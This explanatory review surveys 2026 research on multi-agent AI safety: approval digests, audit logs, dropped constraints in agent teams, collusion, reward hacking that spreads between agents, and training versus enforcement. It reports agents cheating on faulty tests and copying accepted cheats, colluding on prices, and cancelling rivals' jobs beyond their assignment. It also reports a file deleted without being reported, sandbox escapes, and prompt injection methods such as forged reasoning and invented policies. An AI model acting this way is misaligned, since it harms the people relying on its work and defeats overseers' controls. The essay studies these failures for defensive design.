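A matching digest shows that one file is unchanged, but a script often reads other files. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Hossen, 2026) examined the histories of 20 public software projects. In each, Hossen chose a file that someone might approve, such as the instructions for releasing a new version, and listed the other files that determine what it does. Of 542 saved changes that affected any of these files, 296 (54.6%) left the chosen file untouched. One project contributed 130 of the 296, and without it the share falls to 43.6%.

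These were ordinary edits by developers, but an attacker could make one too. Hossen demonstrated this on a copy of one project by changing one line in a settings file. The edit lowered the number of human approvals required for high-risk changes from one to zero, but the digest of the approved file still matched.

An approval could instead cover every file that the run reads. In these projects, that would have required a new approval after about one change in ten. It could also cover a snapshot of the whole project, with the run using exactly that snapshot, but any later edit would then invalidate the approval.

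Listing the right files was harder than computing the digest. Hossen asked two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, to produce approval records for sets of files. Of the 62 records, 59 covered every necessary file that was present. Two of the other three were for a cloud deployment and omitted all 42 files that defined it, though their digests were correct. Hossen concludes that the gate should compute the digest itself and check the agent's list against another source, such as the deployment tool's record of its inputs.

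### Faults that only testing exposed

Jing's benchmark also revealed four faults in the system's code that a design review had missed. In an early version, the digest covered the structured request but not the script, so an agent could swap the script after approval. Jing tried seven such swaps with a decoy file in place, and two deleted it. After Jing added the byte recheck, none did. Another fault let agents reuse approvals. The system blocked 77.8% of reuse attempts at first, and all of them once approvals were single-use.

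A third fault made the system look safer than it was. A coding error caused two kinds of structured request to crash every time, and the system treated each crash as a denial. Anyone counting only blocked attacks would have seen an improvement, even though part of the system had stopped working.

The last fault lost audit records when several processes wrote to the log at once. With two processes, 9.66% of the entries disappeared, and with eight, 31.32% did. The log had appeared complete in the main benchmark, which ran one case at a time. Locking the file during each write stopped the losses in repeated tests, but made each write take about 4.5 times as long.

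### Knowing whether a log is complete

Losses like these can be hard to notice. Many audit logs use a hash chain, in which each entry contains a digest computed from its own contents and the previous entry's digest. Altering an old entry breaks every later link. But if the newest entries go missing, the remaining chain is still valid.

Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a system that saves a record of each decision before answering the agent, and gives no decision if it can't save the record. Shaw crashed, froze and disconnected the system's components in 70 runs with 155,946 requests, and every decision that reached a client had a record. Shaw then let the database confirm each record before writing it to disk. With that change, crashes erased the records of seven decisions that clients had already received, but every chain of records still passed verification.

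Saving each decision first limits how many the system can return per second. On Shaw's laptop, one customer's agents could get a median of 58.5 decisions per second before delays became too long, and a slower database lowered that limit sharply. Even a complete log of decisions can also include approvals for actions that never ran. In the fault tests, 4,548 decisions arrived after the client software's two-second timeout, so an agent that requires an answer before acting would not have taken those actions.

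An agent that keeps its own log can also omit actions from it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a firm that says a person approves every external email. The agent's signed log contains three emails and passes every check, but the mail server's log contains four from the same account. Zhao also cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues with 28 planted omissions and false entries. A log kept outside the agent software revealed all 28, while a hash chain on the software's own log revealed none.

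The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to support automatic logging, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. Zhao points out that the Act doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. To check that a person approved every email, an auditor would need the mail server's list of sent emails and a separate authorisation server's list of approvals, with each approval naming the recipient and the attachment. A click recorded in the agent's chat window wouldn't be enough, because the agent's own software wrote that record.

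The company in the payment example could use its bank statement in the same way, matching each payment to an approval for the same amount and account. A payment with no match would mean that either the log had lost an entry or nobody had approved the payment.

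## Dropped constraints, collusion and copied misconduct in divided systems

A divided system can do things that a single agent would have refused, even when every payment matches a valid approval. Splitting a task changes the information each agent has about it and can separate the agent that detects a problem from the agent that could act on it.

### The same model alone and in a team

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, measured this effect by comparing single agents with teams of the same model on 12 tasks. In ten of them, a consultancy writes a proposal for a client whose request invites misconduct. Each request is based on a real enforcement action by a US federal agency. In the other two, a software team builds a program that either recommends news articles or decides which hospital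 patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In every task, a business goal conflicts with an ethical one. For example, false news stories attract more views, and treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one.

Each agent in the consultancy has a role, such as research director or cost analyst, and emails the agents on its contact list. A communication director writes the final proposal. The single agent receives the list of roles and simulates the discussion before writing its proposal. Seven models then grade each proposal from 1 to 7 for business value and for ethics, and the scores are rescaled from 0 to 1. The ethics rubric comes from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models, so the ethics score measures how well a proposal meets the developer's own standard.

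With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams scored higher on business and lower on ethics than single agents. In one task, the client was a bank whose most profitable borrowers included poorer households and some minority communities, who often refinanced or paid late fees. The single agent refused to target them and proposed financial-health programmes instead. The team proposed finding customers in low-income postcodes and offering them automatic refinancing, with paperwork to defend the plan to regulators. Shen and colleagues report that the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics on this task, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35.

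Part of the contrast comes from the scoring. A proposal loses marks under the business rubric if it switches to a more ethical problem than the client's, and a refusal gets close to full marks for ethics. Single agents refused more often, which made them look more ethical and less useful. But refusals explain only about a fifth of the ethics gap. Single agents led by 2.92 points on the seven-point scale, and by 2.27 when Shen and colleagues excluded every refusal.

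Online workers found the same gap when they rated 74 of the proposals from 0 to 1 by what would happen if a company carried them out, ignoring cautious wording. Their ratings averaged 0.72 for single agents and 0.38 for teams, compared with 0.85 and 0.42 from the model graders. Leaving out the 14 refusals barely changed the human averages (0.70 and 0.38). Only one person rated each proposal, so agreement between raters can't be measured.

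Shen and colleagues sampled 90 versions of the consultancy, with 3 to 16 agents in hierarchies, hubs, flat groups or random networks. They told some agents to ignore ethics. The share of agents with that instruction affected the ethics score much more than the team's structure, which made little difference.

The results varied greatly by model. Claude Sonnet 4 showed a similar gap, but the newer Claude Opus 4.5 showed almost none on most tasks. GPT-4.1 showed little gap because its single agents also scored poorly on ethics. Teams of GPT-5 Mini agents often failed to send their emails in the right format, so they did worse on the business goal too.

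### How a constraint gets lost

Shen and colleagues looked for causes in the transcripts. In the software team, a manager agent splits the job into subtasks, and any constraint it leaves out of a subtask tends to disappear. In the consultancy, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents with narrow jobs, such as web search or financial projections, did their part without considering the ethics.

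In the news task, the assignment said that no more than 5% of the 50 recommended articles should be false. In one run, the team's documentation kept the aim of minimising misinformation but raised the limit to 20%. Another agent wrote the ranking code, which put the articles with the highest misinformation scores first. As a result, 88% of the team's recommendations were false, compared with 20% for a single agent, which also exceeded the 5% limit.

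This looks more like a misunderstanding than a decision to mislead readers. Putting suspicious articles at the top would be correct in a program that passes them to fact-checkers, and the documentation lists detecting misinformation as one of the program's purposes. The agent that wrote the ranking code may have known only part of what the program was for.

All the coding agents had access to one shared codebase, so no software barrier stopped the agent that wrote the documentation from opening the ranking code, although Shen and colleagues say that neither agent had visibility into the other's work. The roles came from prompts, so the study tests delegation more than enforced compartments. It didn't test an enforced barrier, which might have made the mismatch even harder to catch.

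Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a more direct test of dividing information. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all four agents favoured the worse option, but individual agents also held facts that should have settled the choice in favour of the better one. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

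Most of these groups did worse than a coin toss. The agents could share what they knew, but decisive facts often did not change the group's decision. TeamBench's Planners similarly lost much of the specification when they passed it to their Executors. In the payment system, the only agent that knows a delivery arrived damaged might not mention it, because its role is to check account numbers.

### Objections and approvals that change nothing

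An agent's warning may not prevent harm if the rest of the team can ignore it. In Shen and colleagues' consultancy, some agents raised ethical concerns by email, but others ignored the concerns and then left the objectors out of later emails. The agent writing the proposal therefore heard mostly from agents that had gone along with the request. Some agents that recognised a problem added a caveat or a compliance plan instead of rejecting the idea, so the final proposal contained both the harmful strategy and wording that defended it.

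The software team's formal approval step worked little better. In one run of the news task, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced ranking method but approved the request without mentioning the conflict. Reviewers generally ran the existing tests and approved the work without comparing it with their own.

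Shen and colleagues say that simple review-based remedies failed to close the gap in their experiments, but they give no figures, and their conclusion leaves remedies to future work. It is unclear whether the reviewers saw the whole task or could block a proposal. The account of the causes is based on reading transcripts, so it can't show how much of the gap each cause explains.

Approvals like these can satisfy a separation rule on paper. Suppose the payment company has two identical agents that both draft and approve orders, and software stops either from approving its own. If each approves 95% of the other's orders whether or not they are faulty, the review formula gives:

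odds after review = odds before review × 0.95 / 0.95

The share of faulty payments doesn't change, although the log would look perfect because every payment has a second agent's approval. The company could discover the problem by planting faulty orders and counting how many get through.

Software could also enforce one-way approval, so that a reviewer never submits its own work to an agent it reviews. This would prevent the two agents from trading approvals, but a reviewer could still approve whatever it receives, and similar models would still tend to miss the same faults.

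Agents can combine permissions in the same way. If the reviewer approves 90% of what the drafting agent asks for, and the releasing agent sends every approved order, the drafting agent can get a payment made 90% of the time. No agent holds more permissions than its role allows, but the drafting agent has most of the power the division of duties was supposed to deny it.

### Split tools under one orchestrator

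Shen and colleagues used requests from clients who wanted profit. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents respond when users ask outright for something harmful. It used three existing sets of harmful requests, for agents that control a web browser, write code or operate a desktop computer. The researchers kept the model and the requests the same and changed how the agents were organised.

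In several arrangements, an orchestrator sends steps to specialists that have different tools. With four browser specialists, for instance, one can only click and another can only fill in forms. In a chain, each specialist passes its output to the next. In a mesh, the specialists communicate directly and all of them see the full request. The table shows the share of harmful tasks that GPT-4o completed.

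| Arrangement | Browser (100 tasks) | Code (160 tasks) | Desktop (44 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Orchestrator and one executor | 5.0% | 14.4% | 2.3% |
| Orchestrator and two specialists | 38.0% | 25.6% | 4.5% |
| Orchestrator and four specialists | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain of four specialists | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Mesh of four specialists | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

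Each browser specialist had less power than the single agent, but the orchestrator could use all their tools in turn. Counting the permissions of every agent that an agent can instruct reveals this weakness. Dividing the tools also slightly improved the system's performance on ordinary browser tasks, so a builder who tested only those tasks would have seen no warning sign.

Hagag and colleagues argue that a specialist can't recognise a harmful task from an instruction to click a button. That can't be the whole explanation, because the orchestrator reads the full request, and its refusal rate for harmful browser requests at the planning stage was 94% with one executor but 40% with two specialists. Perhaps breaking a request into small steps for specialists distracts the model from what the steps add up to.

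Letting every agent see the request seemed to help in the browser, where the mesh completed fewer harmful tasks than the other arrangements with specialists. It also completed fewer ordinary tasks (81%, compared with 93% for a single agent). For code, the mesh did no better than four specialists under an orchestrator, and the chain did worst, possibly because a harmful request looks like a legitimate specification once it has passed through a design stage. On the desktop, most arrangements completed two to seven tasks, so the differences between them could be chance.

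Hagag and colleagues also gave the agents a shared history of all actions and reasoning. This changed little in the browser tasks. In the code tasks, it raised the harmful completion rate from 17.5% to 23.8% under an orchestrator and lowered it from 20.6% to 15.0% in the mesh. Neither change is large enough to rule out chance with 160 tasks, so the results don't show that more visibility reliably makes a team safer.

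Models with stronger safety training generally completed few of the harmful browser tasks. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% in any role arrangement, and Claude Sonnet 4 at most 7%. Qwen3-VL's completion rate rose from 9% alone to 40% with two specialists.

### Collusion between agents that should compete

In the cases so far, the agents were supposed to cooperate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) lists miscoordination, conflict and collusion as three ways in which groups of agents fail. Collusion is cooperation between agents that someone else relies on to be independent, so it particularly threatens separation of duties.

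Anthropic tested for collusion in a pricing game with three to eight agents. The agents were sellers with the same costs, and each tried to maximise its own profit. Competition should push prices down towards cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately, and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct channels, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

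Blocking messages between agents may not keep them independent if they can still watch each other's actions. However, matching prices don't prove collusion, because sellers with identical costs would also charge the same price under perfect competition. Anthropic doesn't report how far above cost the matched prices were.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, compared ways of preventing collusion. Two firms, each run by a language model, repeatedly decide how much of two products to make. This is a Cournot market, in which the price of each product falls as total output rises:

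price = α − total output / β

Here α is the price at which demand disappears, and β sets how quickly the price falls. The firms can't send each other messages, but they see past quantities, prices and profits. They can avoid competing by dividing the market, with each firm making mostly one product. The study measures how much more specialised the firms are, and how much more concentrated each market is, than they would be if each firm made its best response to the other. It combines these measures into a collusion level from 0 to 4.

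| | No rules | Prompted ban | Enforced sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion (level 4) | 45 of 90 | 40 of 90 | 5 of 90 |
| Average collusion level | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The prompted ban made little difference on average, but its effect varied between models. It lowered the average level from 3.20 to 2.40 for pairs of Grok-4 Fast agents but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents.

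In the enforced version, an ordinary program checks the market for signs of collusion. It can issue a warning, then fine a firm between 35% and 100% of its profit for the round, and finally suspend it from the market. Firms can also earn credits that reduce their penalties. The sanctions should deter a firm that cares only about profit if:

pS ≥ Δπ

Here p is the chance that collusion triggers a penalty, S is the expected cost of that penalty, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. If collusion earns a firm an extra $300 a round and is penalised half the time, the penalty must cost at least $600.

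Unlike most enforced controls in this field, these sanctions don't block the act, but the software guarantees a consequence. The firms could still choose any quantities within their capacity. In 81 of the 90 runs there was at least one warning, fine or other action, so the firms didn't simply comply from the start.

The drop in severe collusion is large, and all six combinations of models improved. But the program penalises the same kinds of specialisation and concentration that the study uses to measure collusion, so firms could learn to avoid those signs while still keeping prices high. Total profit fell by 16%, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues attribute this partly to the fines, so the fall doesn't show how much customers would gain.

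The enforced version also gave the firms a notice every round with their current status and advice on how to recover, whereas the ban in the prompt was a fixed text. Testing a version with the notices but no fines would show how much the fines contributed.

Fines may not transfer well to other systems. They work here because the models are instructed to maximise profit, and a payment reviewer has no profit to lose. Suspension should transfer better, because software can withdraw an agent's permissions whatever the agent's objective is.

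### Cheating that spreads between agents

Misconduct can also spread without agreement between agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems. Each problem had one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it broke these instructions to pass the faulty test.

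In many of the experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, with each submission labelled as accepted or rejected. The table shows results from several experiments with GPT-5.6 Luna, the model Vaid used most.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 7% |
| A statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| A record containing only honest work | 4% |
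| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
| A cheat whose acceptance an audit had reversed | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, almost always rejecting it | 34% |

The labels affected agents' behaviour even when the code was identical, which suggests that agents treated acceptance as permission. But many agents also copied rejected cheats. Whether accepted or rejected, a cheat in the record shows an agent how to pass a test that honest code can't pass. The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so agents can copy misconduct from the record even when a reviewer catches almost all of it.

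Another experiment also supports limiting what agents see of one another. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted moved on to a different problem, where the record held nothing to copy. There, 70% of them cheated, against 32% of agents that had never seen an accepted cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so starting a new context removed most of the effect.

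Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. Other differences between the groups could explain part of that gap, since most agents weren't randomly assigned a cheating neighbour. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

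Isolating agents blocks warnings as well as cheats, because both spread through the same channels. In one experiment with unlabelled code, a warning in the team chat cut the number of agents that cheated from 54 to 18 out of 84. In the networks, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% with warnings and 30% without them. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat, and 82% of agents then cheated despite a warning.

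A better design might let warnings through and keep failed submissions out. Vaid suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and proposes studying whether removing rejected cheats from the record stops cheating from spreading. These experiments tested neither remedy. Isolation also wouldn't prevent the first cheat. In one set of teams, a third of the agents cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy.

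The effect isn't universal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so one company's models aren't necessarily safer in every setting.

Shared channels have also caused problems outside these experiments. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes cheating, which their prompt forbade, among 100 DeepMind agents that shared a bulletin board while working on 71 mathematics problems. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes OpenAI agents that used exploits other agents had posted on a message board. Agents can therefore combine their abilities through a shared board even when their permissions remain separate.

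### Giving every agent the constraints

The most obvious remedy for lost constraints is to attach them to every subtask. A program could copy the user's exact words into each one, so no manager agent could shorten or omit them. In the news task, the agent writing the ranking code would then have seen the 5% limit. Shen and colleagues didn't test this remedy, though their findings suggest it.

Software can guarantee that an agent receives a constraint, but other results suggest that this would help only partly, because the constraint is still just an instruction in a prompt. Every agent in Vaid's experiments had the rule against cheating in its own instructions, and most still broke it after seeing a cheat that had been accepted. Both firms in the Cournot market also had the ban on collusion in their prompts.

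Giving every agent every constraint can also defeat compartmentalisation. If the payment company is secretly investigating a supplier, an instruction not to pay that supplier would reveal the investigation to every agent. A program that holds the list of blocked suppliers and stops the payment would protect the secret better.

Software can check constraints that apply to the finished work. A program could block publication of a list of articles if more than 5% were false, provided it had reliable labels. The enforced command limit in Heng's TeamBench experiment worked this way.

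No simple program can decide whether a loan proposal is predatory. Instead, a reviewing agent could receive the client's full request and the complete proposal. Software could hold the proposal until the reviewer approved it, and deliver every objection to the reviewer so that other agents couldn't exclude the objector. This design would address both failures in Shen and colleagues' transcripts, but it would concentrate information in one agent and depend on that agent's error rates. A fair test would compare this design with a single agent on the same requests, counting the legitimate proposals it blocked as well as the harmful ones it let through.

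## Architecture compared with training

A reviewer that receives a client's whole request still has to recognise that a loan proposal is predatory. Permission settings do not give it that ability, but better training might.

If the software is sound, enforcement rules out the actions on a defined list, but not any that somebody forgot to list. Training can make harmful actions less likely, including unlisted ones, but it can't rule any of them out.

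### How small rates accumulate

If an agent breaks a rule with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one violation in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Llama chose a forbidden tool 4% of the time in Uppala's test of an allowlist given in the prompt. At that rate, the chance of at least one violation in 50 attempts is 87%, compared with about 5% at a rate of 0.1%. Even at 0.1%, the chance reaches 50% after 693 attempts, or about a week for a company that processes 100 invoices a day.

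Real attempts are rarely independent. If one company in ten receives invoices with wording that makes its agent fail 40% of the time, and the other companies' agents never fail, the average rate is still 4%. But only about 10% of the companies will have a violation in 50 invoices, and each of those will have about 20. An attacker who finds wording that works will also use it again. Violations can spread between agents too, as Vaid found, so a rate measured on a single agent may underestimate the rate in a team.

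Enforced controls can also fail, and a gap may stay open on every attempt until somebody notices it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet. OpenAI's models got out of an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*.

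When a barrier is missing, the model's own behaviour is the main protection left. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. The test was a hacking exercise with the usual cyber safeguards off, so the rate is weak evidence of how often this would happen in invoice processing.

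Training and enforcement act on different parts of the risk:

P(forbidden action succeeds) = P(attempt) × P(software fails, given the attempt)

Training makes a model less likely to try to get past a barrier, and software enforcement makes an attempt less likely to succeed. The OpenAI case shows that the software's failure rate is not fixed, because a capable model can search the barrier for flaws.

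### What a newer model did for a team

The closest direct evidence on whether better models fix a team's problems comes from Shen and colleagues, who repeated their comparison of single agents and teams after replacing Claude Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5. They fitted this equation to the scores:

score = baseline + β₁ × team + β₂ × new model + β₃ × (team × new model)

Here "team" is 1 for a team and 0 for a single agent, and "new model" is 1 for Opus 4.5. The effect of working in a team is therefore β₁ with the old model and β₁ + β₃ with the new one. On scales from 0 to 1, the results were:

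| Task | Team's ethics penalty, Opus 4.1 | Team's ethics penalty, Opus 4.5 | Team's business advantage, Opus 4.1 | Team's business advantage, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 | 0.550 | 0.062 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 | 0.163 | 0.013 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 | 0.087 | 0.098 |

In the consultancy and sepsis tasks, the penalty nearly disappeared without any change to the team's structure, but so did most of the team's business advantage. Adding the coefficients shows that the consultancy team scored 0.50 higher on ethics and 0.58 lower on business with Opus 4.5 than with Opus 4.1. More refusals would produce this pattern, so the improvement may partly reflect the team being more willing to turn clients away.

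In the news task, Opus 4.5 raised the ethics scores of single agents and teams by the same 0.213, so the penalty for using a team stayed constant. A team running Opus 4.5 scored about 0.07 higher than a single agent running the old model, but still lower than a single agent running Opus 4.5.

How the team divided this task may explain the remaining gap. With Opus 4.1, single agents mostly combined a language model's predictions with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines. Teams almost always left the safeguards out. A coding agent that never receives the 5% limit on false articles can't apply it, however well trained it is.

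This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of training, because Opus 4.5 is also a more capable model, and a more capable manager might pass on constraints more accurately whatever its values. A cleaner test would give extra safety training to one copy of a model and not to another, then run each copy alone and in teams.

### Permissions broader than assignments

Permissions usually depend on an agent's role and change slowly, so they may not match its current assignment, which can change every hour. *Permitted but Unauthorized* studies this mismatch with pairs of agents that compete for shared resources. In one simulation, each agent's instructions make it responsible for preparing its own software release, but its permissions also let it cancel the other agent's jobs.

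In the competitive condition, an agent's reward depended on how it did relative to its rival:

reward = 50 + (own score − rival's score) / 2

An agent that scores 0 while its rival scores 100 gets no reward. If the agent cancels the rival's release, both scores are 0 and its reward rises to 50. The experiment varied the reward, whether the prompt listed actions against the rival among the agent's options, and whether it stated their consequences. The table gives the number of runs, out of 52, in which an agent interfered with its rival when the prompt listed such actions.

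| Reward depends on | Consequence stated | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own result | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | Yes | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Result relative to rival | No | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Result relative to rival | Yes | 18 | 52 | 48 |

When the prompt didn't list these actions, no agent interfered in any of the 624 runs. Leaving tempting actions out of the prompt is therefore an easy precaution, but it isn't an enforced control, because the agents still had the tools and permissions to take them.

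The newer models Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 didn't interfere in any of 100 runs. However, in one version of a second simulation, an incident queue, Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 each interfered in nine of ten runs, and the newer models had only ten runs each on that version. No interference in ten runs is compatible with a true rate as high as 26%. Opus 5.5 also showed signs of suspecting that it was being tested.

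About 88% of the new models' refusals mentioned harm or fairness, and only about 28% mentioned that the resource belonged to the other agent. A model that reasons this way might interfere whenever it judges interference to be harmless, including when it is wrong.

The paper argues that organisations can't reissue permissions for every task, so an agent has to respect its assignment even when nothing stops it from exceeding it. Its defence experiment weakens this argument, because a short program that looked up who was responsible for each resource blocked every attempt to interfere. In the incident queue, interference had made the rival miss an avoidable deadline in 15 of 40 runs with Sonnet 4.5 and 14 of 40 with DeepSeek, but no rival missed one with the program in place.

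The program worked because the experiment had a complete written record of assignments. Real teams often assign work in conversation, and two people may disagree about who owns a job. The case for training is strongest there, since software can't enforce an assignment that nobody has recorded.

Training may also be the only remedy for harm that an agent does within its assignment. In the incident queue, an agent could exaggerate the severity of its own incident to take a slot from its rival. The program allowed this because the agent was changing only its own incident. Exaggeration was rare, but it made a rival miss its deadline in one run where a model acted as the gatekeeper. The new Claude models weren't part of this experiment, so it is unclear whether they would exaggerate less.

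### How much current models differ

A builder who can't train a model can still choose one, and models differ greatly in how often they cheat when completing ordinary tasks, judging by Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The tracker covers agents built on 20 models and averages each model's cheating rate over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

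| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The Claude and Grok figures come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Replacing the worst model in the table with the best would cut the cheating rate by a factor of almost 80 without changing any permissions. Even at the best rate, there would be a 33% chance of at least one violation in 50 independent runs. The chance in everyday use could be much lower, because the scenarios give agents an opportunity to cheat that most tasks don't.

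Models may also be getting better at respecting sandbox limits. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Anthropic said Claude Mythos 5.2 was less prone to escape sandboxes in controlled tests.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong added safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while customers have to apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic therefore doesn't rely on training alone to limit misuse of the model.

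These comparisons don't isolate training either. The models differ in size, data and ability, and a stronger model may cheat less because it can finish more tasks honestly. UK AISI, the British institute, found cheating in all five models it examined in its own cybersecurity tests, and it calls its results lower bounds because its automated monitor can miss cases. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. According to the report, the institute thinks cheating depends largely on how developers train a model, including its alignment training, and not only on the model's capability. That seems likely, but a comparison of five models that differ in many ways can't establish it.

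### Training against planted instructions

One experiment holds the underlying model fixed. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) compares Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign-70B, a version of the same model with extra training to resist prompt injection. Each model acted as an email assistant with a tool for sending replies.

In the main test, the user asked only for a summary of emails. One version of each email claimed that company policy had already authorised the assistant to reply, while the other said only that an automatic reply would be fine. The assistant should have sent nothing in either case. In a separate test on 4,300 emails with more typical planted instructions, the researchers asked the models to flag anything suspicious.

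| | Llama 3.3 70B | SecAlign-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Sent a reply, email claimed authority | 54.0% | 88.2% |
| Sent a reply, no such claim | 49.8% | 85.1% |
| Flagged a typical planted instruction | 89.8% | 54.6% |

The extra training made the assistant worse on all three measures. It doesn't seem to have made the model more susceptible to claims of authority, since such claims raised the reply rate by only 3 points for SecAlign and 4 for Llama. SecAlign replied more often in general. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that the training suppressed reactions to familiar attack wording, or was based on a simpler situation in which the assistant should never act on what it reads.

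These rates don't measure serious attacks, because an unnecessary acknowledgement does little harm and the assistant's instructions allowed it to act when appropriate. The test also couldn't show any benefit from the training against typical planted instructions, because neither model sent an email in response to them. Still, the result shows that training a model for one kind of resistance can worsen its judgement in related cases.

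Software could have prevented all of these replies by removing the sending tool whenever the user asked only for a summary. Some component would then have to infer from a casual request which tools the user meant to allow, which is easy when users choose from a fixed menu of tasks but not in free conversation.

Attackers can also adapt to trained models. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built an automated attacker that rewrote its emails to make a forbidden action look appropriate, for instance by inventing a policy. It succeeded 96.7% of the time against an email assistant, while fewer than 1% of fixed attacks had succeeded against the same assistant.

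*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) offers an explanation for why models confuse data with instructions. Developers put markers around each stretch of text to show whether it came from the user, a tool or the model's own reasoning, and train the model to give each source a different level of authority. Ye and colleagues tested whether models keep track of those markers.

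They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify each kind of marker from the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They put identical passages inside every kind of marker so that the probe couldn't rely on wording. They then marked an entire conversation with gpt-oss-20b as coming from the user. The probe still gave passages of the model's earlier reasoning an average probability of 85% of being its own reasoning and only 2% of being the user's words, so the style of the text had affected the activations more than its marker had.

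An attacker can exploit this by writing in the style of the model's reasoning. Ye and colleagues asked agents to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. The plain command succeeded 26% of the time against gpt-oss-20b and at most 2% of the time against every other model. When the researchers added forged reasoning that justified the upload, the command succeeded 56% to 70% of the time.

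The style of forged reasoning seems to affect the attack's success, not just correlate with it. In tests on harmful chat requests, rewriting the reasoning in a different style while keeping its argument cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. Rewriting can change more than style, but the drop is large. The tested models date from 2025, so current ones may be less vulnerable.

If this account is right, a model can score well against known attacks by recognising their wording, without learning to identify who wrote each piece of text. CaMeL and FIDES do not rely on the model for this, because the surrounding software records where each piece came from.

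Properties other than resistance to planted instructions can also change between releases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model roughly matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. But when tested as an agent without Anthropic's production safeguards, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models evaluated. A company that upgrades for one improvement therefore has to retest the model's other behaviours.

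### Steering a model while it runs

Activation steering, a third kind of remedy, changes a model's activations while it generates text and leaves its weights alone. In *Mind Your Own Role* (October 2026), Yang and colleagues use it to stop agents from doing each other's work. They prepare the steering for each role in two steps.

1. They run the model on the same subtasks with and without the role's instructions. The average difference in activations gives a vector v that points towards following the role.
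2. They collect examples of agents that kept to the role and agents that didn't, then train a small detector to estimate from the activations the probability p that the agent is overstepping.

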